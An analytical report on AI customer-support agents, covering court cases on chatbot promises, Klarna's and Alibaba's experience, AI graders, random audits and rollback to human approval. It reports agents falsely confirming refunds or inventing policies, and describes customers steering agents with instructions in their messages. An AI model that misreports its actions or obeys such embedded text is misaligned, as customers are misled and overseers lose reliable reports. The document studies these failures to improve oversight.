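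A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about an unintended promise. In June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. According to City News Service, when he objected, the app replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It also suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that under this ruling, an AI system's promise does not bind the provider because it does not express the provider's intention. Chinese courts ask instead whether the provider was at fault, for example by failing to warn users clearly about errors.

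The Chinese case is very different from customer support because the user asked a general assistant about somebody else's institution. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, and a customer who asks a shop's AI agent about the shop's refunds is in much the same position. Even where a promise does not bind the shop as a contract, the customer may have spent money because of it, and the Canadian tribunal awarded damages on that basis.

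### Customers who cannot reach a person

An AI agent can also fail a customer without writing anything false. It may keep repeating advice she has already tried, or close the case because she stopped replying. Each message can look reasonable on its own, so someone checking replies one at a time would miss the problem.

Customers describe such loops in *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, an undated discussion on Cursor's forum. One customer says the company took more than $2,000 for an annual plan, and that asking to return to monthly billing within about three days led to "an endless loop of automated or heavily templated responses". Another was charged for four months without using the product, and says a "Billing Support Executive" refused a refund by citing a clause that is not in the terms of service. A moderator replied that the forum team had no access to billing and sent people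 with such problems back to email.

These are customers' accounts, and the claim that AI wrote the emails is mostly their inference. Human support workers also paste standard texts and can misremember a clause. One customer refers to "Sam AI", which may mean that some emails carried the label Truell had promised. In another thread, *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, a customer complains that every published address leads to AI replies. The answer there advises asking explicitly for a human review, which may take "a few replies". If that is accurate, customers could reach a person if they knew how to ask.

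From 1 January 2027, businesses in California with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer who asks for a person or arrange a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Fines will be up to $5,000 per violation. The same article reports that Zendesk no longer charges companies for conversations that a human finishes, which gives them one less reason to avoid handing a case over.

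A time limit helps customers who know that something is wrong. It does little for someone who believes an invented policy and leaves satisfied.

### False confirmations, disclosures and manipulation

A customer who reads "I have issued your refund" will usually wait for the money, even if the refund was never issued. If refunds take five days, she has no reason to write again until the sixth day, and the shop counts her case as solved until then. Most of the failed attempts in Li and colleagues' simulations also ended with a normal closing message.

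False confirmations are among the easier errors to prevent, because the company's own software records whether the action happened. A shop, for example, can let the system confirm a refund only after the payment software has returned a transaction number. A reviewer who sees only the text would be less reliable than this check, since a false confirmation can be worded exactly like a true one.

Disclosures of personal information are also hard to spot in the text of a reply. If the AI agent opens the account of another customer with the same name, it may write a polite, accurate update about the wrong person's parcel. If the system draws on old cases, as Zendesk's assistant sometimes does, any name or address left in them could end up in a new reply. The shop can reduce both risks by letting the AI agent read only the verified customer's records and by removing personal details from old cases.

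Customers can manipulate an AI agent because the model reads their messages as part of the same input as the shop's instructions. Customers have always lied to support staff about damaged goods, and a false story can also mislead an AI agent. The new risk is that text in a message can change how the system applies its rules. A support worker who reads an odd instruction in a customer's email will normally ignore it or ask a supervisor, but a model may follow it. Once one customer finds wording that works, others can copy it, and the system may give them all the same response.

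The safest protection is a limit outside the model, such as the payment check in the headphones case, because no wording in a customer's message can change the payment record. That check does not cover the AI agent's replies, so a manipulated agent could still promise a discount.

It is also unclear who bears the loss from such a promise. The Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a slanted question, because the questions in their case were neutral. Moffatt's question was also ordinary. A customer who deliberately extracted a promise would find it harder to argue that she reasonably relied on it, at least under the test the Canadian tribunal used.

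### One fault in many replies

Support workers usually make isolated mistakes, but an AI agent that misreads a carrier's new status code may give the same wrong answer every time the code appears.

Suppose $q$ customers a day receive the same wrong answer, a share $r$ of them complain, complaints arrive $d$ days after the reply, and staff recognise the pattern after $k$ complaints. By then, the expected number of wrong replies is about

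$$\frac{k}{r}+q\,d.$$

If the new code affects 5% of the shop's 3,000 weekly delivery questions, about 21 customers a day get the wrong answer. Suppose one in 20 of them complains, four days after the reply, and staff notice the pattern at the third complaint. By then, the shop will have sent about 146 wrong replies over a week. If only one in 100 complains, the total is about 386 over two and a half weeks. These complaint rates are assumptions, but they show that the number of wrong replies can depend more on how few customers complain than on how fast the system replies.

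If one of ten workers misread the code in the same way, the formula would give about 69 wrong replies, spread over a month. This total is closer to the AI agent's than their difference in speed might suggest, because it still takes about 60 wrong replies to produce three complaints. But during that month, the worker might mention the code to a colleague, or a supervisor might correct her. The AI agent has no casual conversations with colleagues in which it could learn that everyone else reads the code differently.

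Writing again also helps a customer less when an AI agent replies than when human workers do. Suppose each worker answers customs questions wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. A customer who asks three different workers has a 0.1% chance of getting three wrong answers. If the AI agent always gets customs questions wrong, she gets three wrong answers, and their agreement may convince her that they are right. Workers' errors are not always independent, since a whole team can rely on the same outdated returns article.

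In the three best-documented cases, people outside the company raised the problem.

| | Air Canada | Cursor | Aesthetify |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Passengers could claim a discount after travel | Each subscription covered one device | The directors were medical specialists |
| Who raised it | The passenger | Users on public forums | A consumer association |
| Time until the company admitted it | 89 days after the reply | About a week | 20 days after the reply |
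| Known cost | C$812.02 | One refund and an unknown number of cancellations | €260, interest and court costs |

Moffatt sent emails for months, kept a screenshot and then went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Most people would probably have given up earlier. If the chatbot's answer was a fixed text, other passengers who asked the same question will have received it too, and some may have paid the full fare without complaining. The decision covers only Moffatt's complaint, so the C$812.02 does not include anything the error cost other passengers.

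One advantage of a repeated error is that the company can stop it in one place. Aesthetify could change its chatbot's answers for every visitor at once, whereas a manager correcting a misunderstanding among 200 support workers has to reach all of them. But the company first has to learn about the error, and customer complaints are a slow way to find out.

### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a common example of a business that automated support and then changed its mind. Its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that in 2024 the company said the assistant did the work of 700 support workers. Klarna expected its total staff to shrink from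 5,000 to 2,000, mainly by not replacing people who left.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began testing a system in which freelance support workers log in from home when needed, and planned eventually to replace its outsourced staff with them.

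Klarna added human support for customers who wanted it, but this was a smaller change than "hiring humans again" suggests. The company told Fortune that, apart from the freelance support workers, it was still not replacing employees who left. Sacra reports that by early 2026, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time workers, at least a fifth more than in 2024.

The reason for the change is also uncertain. Goldman's article quotes a security executive who says Klarna made it after complaints about hallucinations, but Siemiatkowski attributed it to lower quality in general, which could mean wrong answers, correct answers that customers found unhelpful, or too much difficulty reaching a person. Klarna's figures for conversations and equivalent workers don't show which, because a wrong answer counts towards both totals.

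Klarna has since moved from answering customers' questions towards acting for them. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (November 2026) announces a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that can find and buy products. An error by the assistant could lead to an unwanted purchase, which is harder to put right than a bad explanation.

### How often people and AI systems are wrong

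Incidents that reach the news show how AI agents fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. A serious error in 0.1% of the Klarna assistant's first-month conversations would have affected 2,300 customers. That would be more than enough to fill a news article, but a human support team with the same error rate would be doing very well. A worker who misstated a refund rule over the phone would also be less likely to make the news, and the customer would rarely have a screenshot.

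Companies tend to publish how much work their AI systems do, such as Salesforce's 85% resolution rate, Klarna's 850 equivalent workers and the 80% of employee requests at Anysphere. These figures don't measure how likely a customer is to get a wrong answer.

T-Tech's blind ratings are better evidence. They showed no significant difference in correctness between automation and workers alone. However, the automated group included chats that the system had passed to a worker, so the experiment shows that a mixed system can match a team of people, not that the AI agent would have matched them on every case. Passing difficult cases to workers may largely explain why the scores were similar.

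Error rates for human workers are harder to find. In Stoianov and colleagues' study at the same company, workers' mistakes affected at most about 5% of the replies that reviewers inspected. That is a rough upper limit for one topic, but an AI agent with a 2% error rate would compare well with it. The shop should therefore not require perfection from its AI agent if it has never measured its staff's error rate. It could have the same people score 300 replies from staff and 300 from the AI agent, on the same mix of questions and without knowing who wrote them. If the error rates were 5% and 2%, the scorers would expect to find about 15 wrong replies from staff and 6 from the AI agent.

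The scores should reflect how serious each error is and whether it repeats. Fifteen different slips, most of which only make the customer send a second email, might do less harm than six wrongly refused refunds. If all six refusals came from the same misread rule, the shop could correct the rule and remove most of the AI agent's errors at once. If the shop missed the connection, the AI agent would keep refusing every customer the rule applied to.

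## Takeovers, audits and rollback after approval ends

Alibaba ran a randomised experiment on Taobao in which support workers watched an AI agent's conversations and could take over. The results depended heavily on when and why the workers stepped in.

### The Taobao experiment

The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 support workers. Alibaba gave the AI agent to 302 randomly selected workers, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the test, so that lasting differences between workers would not distort the comparison. The data covered 680,676 chats.

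The AI agent handled only standard problems covered by Alibaba's written procedures, and more than half of its chats were about payments. The system also labelled suitable chats in the control group, so the researchers could compare the two groups on the same kinds of problem.

Two algorithms determined when to call in the worker, who could also step in unprompted. One looked for wording that suggested frustration, and the other for signs that the customer now wanted something the agent could not handle. Neither checked whether the agent's answers were correct, so they would not have called in the worker if a customer calmly accepted a wrong refund deadline.

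| Chats | Share of all chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Suitable for AI | 5.8% | −15% | no clear change | −0.41 |
| Handled by people alone | 94.2% | −2% | no clear change | +0.09 |

For chats suitable for AI, the finding on repeat contacts is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated a rise of 2.3 percentage points when they analysed the data by day, which was not statistically significant, but a significant rise of 2.5 points when they analysed the data by hour.

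The third row is more surprising, because the AI agent had no part in those chats. Workers who had the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. They had as many chats open as before, but the agent was doing some of the typing in the others.

This small benefit applied to 16 times as many chats as the loss in ratings, so the average customer may have been slightly better off. If both effects stayed the same size, the losses would outweigh the gains once the AI agent handled more than about 18% of chats. The benefit could also grow as the agent handles more chats, but the experiment did not test this.

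### Early and late takeovers

Workers took over about 65% of the chats that the AI agent started. To find out which takeovers helped, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that control-group workers had handled alone. They matched the chats on factors including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past results.

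| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

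The changes in length given here differ from those in the paper because the paper reports logarithmic coefficients as percentages. That is nearly accurate for small changes, but it overstates a 48% reduction as 64.6%.

Takeovers for technical reasons worked well but took extra time. In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for an order and received only 598 back. The AI agent confirmed that the refund had gone through and told her there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the missing amount was a service fee and arranged to refund that too.

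Takeovers after a frustration alarm went badly. They usually came late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm, and took the initiative to explain or follow up in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. They showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest *learned helplessness* as the explanation, in which people stop trying because they believe their effort makes no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation in *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business.

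The study did not test that explanation directly, and a late takeover may leave less to write. Pay may also have played a part. Workers could earn a quality bonus on chats that were unsuitable for AI, but their pay for the others apparently depended only on the number of chats. They therefore had little financial reason to rescue a difficult conversation, although the same was true when the problem was technical.

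The comparison also exaggerates how badly these takeovers went. The researchers selected AI chats in which the customer had become frustrated, then compared them with human chats that had only started similarly. Many customers in the human chats probably never became frustrated, so their ratings would have been higher even if every takeover had gone perfectly.

This bias works in the opposite direction for the chats that nobody took over, which should have been the easiest. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than similar human chats. These chats were so numerous that they account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings across the agent's chats. These customers came back no more often than others, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated, not what it did for them. If so, detecting frustration sooner would not restore most of the lost satisfaction.

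Earlier takeovers would still help some customers. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so before the customer had become very frustrated. Fewer of their customers came back, although the evidence for that decrease is weak. These workers may also have chosen the chats they thought they could save.

A company could assign some workers only to supervision, so that they notice trouble sooner. But these supervisors would spend their days with customers the AI agent had already annoyed, and Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for such a job. The company might also lose the improvement in chats handled by people alone, which came from workers who did both jobs. Alibaba did not test dedicated supervisors, so it is unclear which arrangement is better.

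### Lost corrections

A takeover leaves a record of what a person did instead, but most autonomous replies leave no such record. Suppose the shop has grown and now sends 10,000 automatic replies a week, of which 1% are wrong. When reviewers read every draft and caught half of the errors, the shop collected 50 corrections a week. Now all 100 wrong replies go out and the shop collects no corrections. It can no longer estimate its error rate from the log, and it has no new examples of these mistakes for training.

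The shop still gets human answers to the cases that the AI agent escalates, but those cases are a misleading sample. The agent escalates the messages that its critic scores low and sends the ones that score high, including any mistakes among them. If the shop retrained its model only on escalated cases, the model would get no examples of those mistakes.

*PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking the quality of online content, warns that evaluations can become biased if the records do not show how each judgment came about. Suppose workers find that 200 of 500 escalated drafts were wrong, and a random check of 100 sent replies finds one error. Pooling the two groups would give an error rate of 34%, although the best estimate for the sent replies is 1%. The shop has to record each case's chance of being checked, so that a reply sampled at a rate of 1 in 100 counts as 100 sent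 replies, while an escalated case counts as one.

The shop has several substitutes for the lost corrections, each with its own blind spots.

| Source | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Those a customer notices and objects to | Those a customer believes |
| Reopened cases and repeat contacts | Unsolved problems | Those that come to light after the counting period |
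| Satisfaction scores | Replies that annoy customers | Friendly replies with wrong facts |
| AI graders | Replies that contradict the documents | Those that repeat a mistake in the documents |
| Audit samples | Anything the auditor can check | Rare errors and small increases |

### Complaints, repeat contacts and ratings

A sudden rise in complaints is worth investigating, but a week with few complaints may only mean that customers believed what they read. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) of Meta describe how they grade AI agents that answer customers for businesses. They cite evidence that direct feedback can be rare and come mostly from a small group of users. On Taobao, customers rated only 17% of chats.

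A count of repeat contacts includes customers who would never file a complaint. When T-Tech's newer AI agent, which answers questions about the referral programme, replaced a scripted bot, it increased the share of conversations that closed without a worker from 63.3% to 80.8%. A closed chat doesn't prove that the customer's problem was solved, so Stoianov and colleagues also measured the share of customers who wrote again within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. This drop makes it unlikely that the agent closed more conversations just by getting rid of customers.

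However, repeat contacts are too common to be a sensitive measure of errors. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Suppose the shop has the same rate, and a wrong answer raises a customer's chance of writing again from 43% to 70%. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, repeat contacts would rise by only about 1 percentage point, which a late delivery van could also cause. Counting repeat contacts for only 48 hours would also be too short to reveal a false refund confirmation.

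Satisfaction scores can also mislead because a company can raise them by transferring difficult cases or frustrated customers to people, which leaves the AI agent with the easy ones. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which describes AI agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Nubank therefore also tracks the share of requests that customers resolve without a person. For card deliveries, a new agent raised that share by 29 percentage points over earlier versions, and a score based on whether customers would recommend the company rose by 37 points. Since the agent was handling more cases, transfers of difficult ones can't explain the higher score.

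Even a genuine satisfaction score is a weak indicator of accuracy. On Taobao, ratings fell sharply in chats that no human took over, but repeat contacts hardly changed.

### AI graders

A second language model can grade every reply after it goes out, so audits don't have to rely on customers' responses, but someone has to check the model's grades.

Luo and Gao describe a panel of AI graders, each checking one thing, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. They measure the panel by its *net detection rate*, the share of faulty conversations it flags minus the share of sound ones it flags. A perfect grader scores 1, and random flagging scores 0.

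The team first compared the panel's live results with labels checked by expert auditors after the panel had been in use for more than a year. The panel's net detection rate for faults by the AI agent was −0.022, no better than chance. Each separate grader had looked acceptable, and the human reviewers working with the graders had been making up for the panel's weakness. Over three further audits, the rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.55, compared with 0.61 for human reviewers working with the graders. For information the business had never supplied, the panel scored 0.69 and the reviewers 0.55.

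The team revised the graders, guidelines and reviewers' training at the same time, so the paper cannot show which change helped. In a daily record for one AI agent, the improvement levelled off after four and a half months.

A grader's mistakes also distort the trend that a company sees. If $e$ is the true share of wrong replies, $f$ the share of correct replies that the grader flags, and $J$ its net detection rate, the expected share of flagged replies is

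$$f + J\,e.$$

Suppose the shop's grader flags 60% of wrong replies and 5% of correct ones, so $J$ is 0.55. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of flagged replies rises from about 5.6% to 7.8%. The dashboard would show an increase of 2.2 points instead of 4, and a reader who took the flagged share for the error rate would have put the initial error rate at 5.6% instead of 1%.

The flagged share also depends on which model grades the answers. Stoianov and colleagues had four models check the same answers from T-Tech's agent for unsupported claims and broken rules. The models flagged 8.6%, 9.5%, 1.5% and 1.7% of the answers. All four ranked this version of the agent above an alternative, so graders may be more useful for choosing between two versions than for estimating an error rate.

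T-Tech relies on trained assessors rather than graders for its final decision. The assessors reviewed 722 segments of live conversations and found critical errors in 0.7%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.6%, against a company limit of 5%. In another review, they found at least one error of any severity in 9.3% of the agent's interactions, compared with 25.9% for the old bot. The agent can look up information but cannot change an account, so these results may not apply to an agent that issues refunds.

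Graders seem to judge tone better than facts. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label how annoyed Taobao customers were, and its labels matched human labels in 87% of a sample of 500. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a grader on an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. The grader and human raters gave almost the same average score for whether answers matched the source text. For correctness, the grader averaged 1.44 out of 2 and people averaged 1.24, and they agreed only slightly on individual answers. The grader received the same passages as the assistant, which helps it detect a contradiction but not a missing or outdated rule.

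Safety may need human judgment most. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared two grading models with people on 242 retail and telecom conversations. The models and people gave similar scores for how efficiently the AI agent handled the conversation. On two safety measures, one concerning irreversible actions, people's scores were three to six times as high as the models' in telecom and up to 1.8 times as high in retail. The models gave higher scores than people did for whether the agent achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. The study compared average scores, so it does not show who was right about a particular conversation.

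Gupta and colleagues trust a grader only after human raters reach a minimum level of agreement, since a model cannot match a standard that people apply inconsistently. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a daily check for content moderation in which people label a random sample of the model's cases. The shop would need a similar check, because a grader that worked well on last year's returns policy may not work on this year's.

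### Auditing 100 replies a week

In a random audit, every sent reply has the same chance of selection, whether or not the customer complained or the grader flagged it. Suppose the shop's auditors read 100 of its 10,000 automatic replies each week, and the shop raises an alarm if they find four or more errors. If $\lambda$ is the number of errors they can expect to find, the chance of an alarm is about

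$$1-\exp(-\lambda)\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right).$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance of finding three errors or fewer. $\lambda$ is 1 at a 1% error rate and 5 at a 5% error rate.

| Error rate | Wrong replies per week | Chance of an alarm each week | Average number of wrong replies by the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 100 | 2% | – |
| 2% | 200 | 14% | 1,400 |
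| 3% | 300 | 35% | 850 |
| 5% | 500 | 73% | 680 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99% | 1,010 |

If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, about 500 wrong replies go out each week, and the alarm sounds in about 73% of weeks. False alarms occur in about 2% of normal weeks, or roughly once a year. The audit is much worse at detecting small increases. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the shop takes seven weeks on average to notice, and by then it has sent about twice as many wrong replies as it would have sent before noticing a jump to 5%.

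Reading 300 replies a week and raising the alarm at eight errors would detect a jump in the error rate to 5% in about 98% of weeks, with false alarms in about 1%. It would detect a 2% rate in only about a quarter of weeks. At five minutes per reply, this larger audit costs $600 a week instead of $200. Reviewing whole conversations takes longer: Singh and colleagues' reviewers needed about 24 to 36 minutes per case to compare the spoken and written versions of each conversation with the ideal one. At that pace, even 100 audits would cost around $1,000 to $1,400.

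These figures assume that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the chance of detecting a 5% error rate in a given week falls from 73% to 35%.

Audits, like the tests before launch, can easily miss a failure in a small category. If 100 of the 10,000 replies concern customs, the auditors will read about one of them a week. The shop could sample each category separately and check more of the replies that could do serious harm, though few shops could match the 400 chats per category that T-Tech samples each day. Borovkov and colleagues report that 12 evaluators shared the work, with three people scoring each chat.

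An audit that measures the error rate well still produces very few corrections, about one a week in this example. Reading the replies that the grader flags can produce more. If the grader flags 60% of wrong replies and 5% of correct ones, about 11 of every 100 flagged replies will be wrong, 11 times as many as in a random sample of the same size. The shop would still need the random sample to measure the error rate and to find the 40% of wrong replies that the grader misses.

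### T-Tech's return to approval

When monitoring detects a problem, the shop needs a safe arrangement to return to. For each category, T-Tech tracks the estimated share of critical actions that workers would accept, how often they reject the last step of a session or fix earlier mistakes, and customer satisfaction. If any measure crosses its limit, software switches off automation for that category, and workers approve critical actions again.

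Their decisions again supply corrections, which had stopped under full automation. T-Tech retrains the model and its critic on recent data, then sets a new threshold for the critic, because a score of 95% from the retrained critic may not mean what it meant before. The new version goes through the calibration stage again before full automation resumes.

Other safeguards can act before a measure crosses its limit. Software checks the logs daily for buttons or screens it does not recognise, which could mean the bank has changed the support program. Fixed rules stop the system if it gets stuck in a loop.

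Borovkov and colleagues do not report how often or how quickly T-Tech has returned categories to approval, so there is little evidence of how well these safeguards work. Some of the measures also depend on workers whom automation removes. Nobody can reject the last step of a session that no worker reviews, so the company has to estimate rejections from the sessions that workers still see. Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that performance on rare cases can deteriorate without this showing in overall figures.

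A rollback also requires reviewers. If the shop went back to approving replies to its 3,000 weekly delivery questions, at 30 seconds each, reviewers would need 25 hours a week. A shop that had already cut the reviewers' jobs would have to make customers wait or keep sending unchecked replies.

Switching off automation also doesn't correct the replies that customers have already received. Gupta and colleagues recommend logging every action the AI agent takes in the company's software, including its lookups and their results. The shop could use such a log to find every customer whose order had a misread status code and write to them without waiting for complaints.

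### OpenAI's tests from flagged conversations

Once the shop has fixed an error, it needs to know if the error returns. OpenAI has its support workers flag strong and weak replies by the system. These become tests that run continuously in production, alongside automatic checks of tone, correctness and policy compliance. Workers can also propose new checks when they notice a pattern. OpenAI gives no error figures, so its account does not show how many mistakes the tests prevent.

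These tests cover only mistakes that somebody has noticed. Workers who mainly handle escalated cases will mostly flag mistakes in those cases, and they may never see a confident wrong answer to a routine question. The shop could partly fill this gap by turning every error found in its random audits into a test.

A saved conversation is also harder to reuse than a single question. If a new version of the AI agent asks for the order number first, the customer's recorded "yes" no longer answers the question. Luo and Gao have a language model play the customer instead. The model must ask for everything the original customer wanted and nothing else, and it may answer questions only with facts from the original conversation or a prepared profile. Otherwise, a change in the simulated customer's request could look like a change in the agent's performance.

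### Workers who see only hard cases

After automation, support workers spend more time on disputes, unusual orders and angry customers. They may lose practice with routine questions, which the shop would need for audits and rollbacks. A worker who has not answered a delivery question in months may not know that the carrier has changed its schedule. One who is used to drafts that are often wrong may also start changing good ones. But hard cases require workers to know the rules closely, which could keep their judgment sharp.

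There is little evidence on whether workers who only supervise AI lose their skills. Wang and colleagues name this as a risk but did not measure it. The workers with the AI agent got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled alone, but the test lasted 17 days, and about 94% of chats still needed a person from start to finish. The result is therefore very weak evidence about someone who sees only escalated cases for a year. Borovkov and colleagues report that workers at T-Tech welcomed having fewer repetitive tasks, but not whether they could still do those tasks well. Stoianov and colleagues did not assess the longer-term effects on workers.

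The closest evidence comes from Meta, where Luo and Gao describe testing reviewers every two weeks on cases with known answers, which led to more than 70 reassignments. On one product, an investigation into poor results raised the share of failed conversations that reviewers detected from 58% to 80%. On another, the share of information gaps they detected rose from 24% to 81%. Luo and Gao do not attribute the low initial rates to lack of practice, and unclear guidelines or poor assignments could also have caused them.

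The shop could use its weekly audit to keep workers in practice. If ten workers shared the 100 replies, each would spend about 50 minutes a week on ordinary cases. The shop could also plant some errors. If workers began to miss more of them, the shop would know that returning a category to approval would protect customers less than before.
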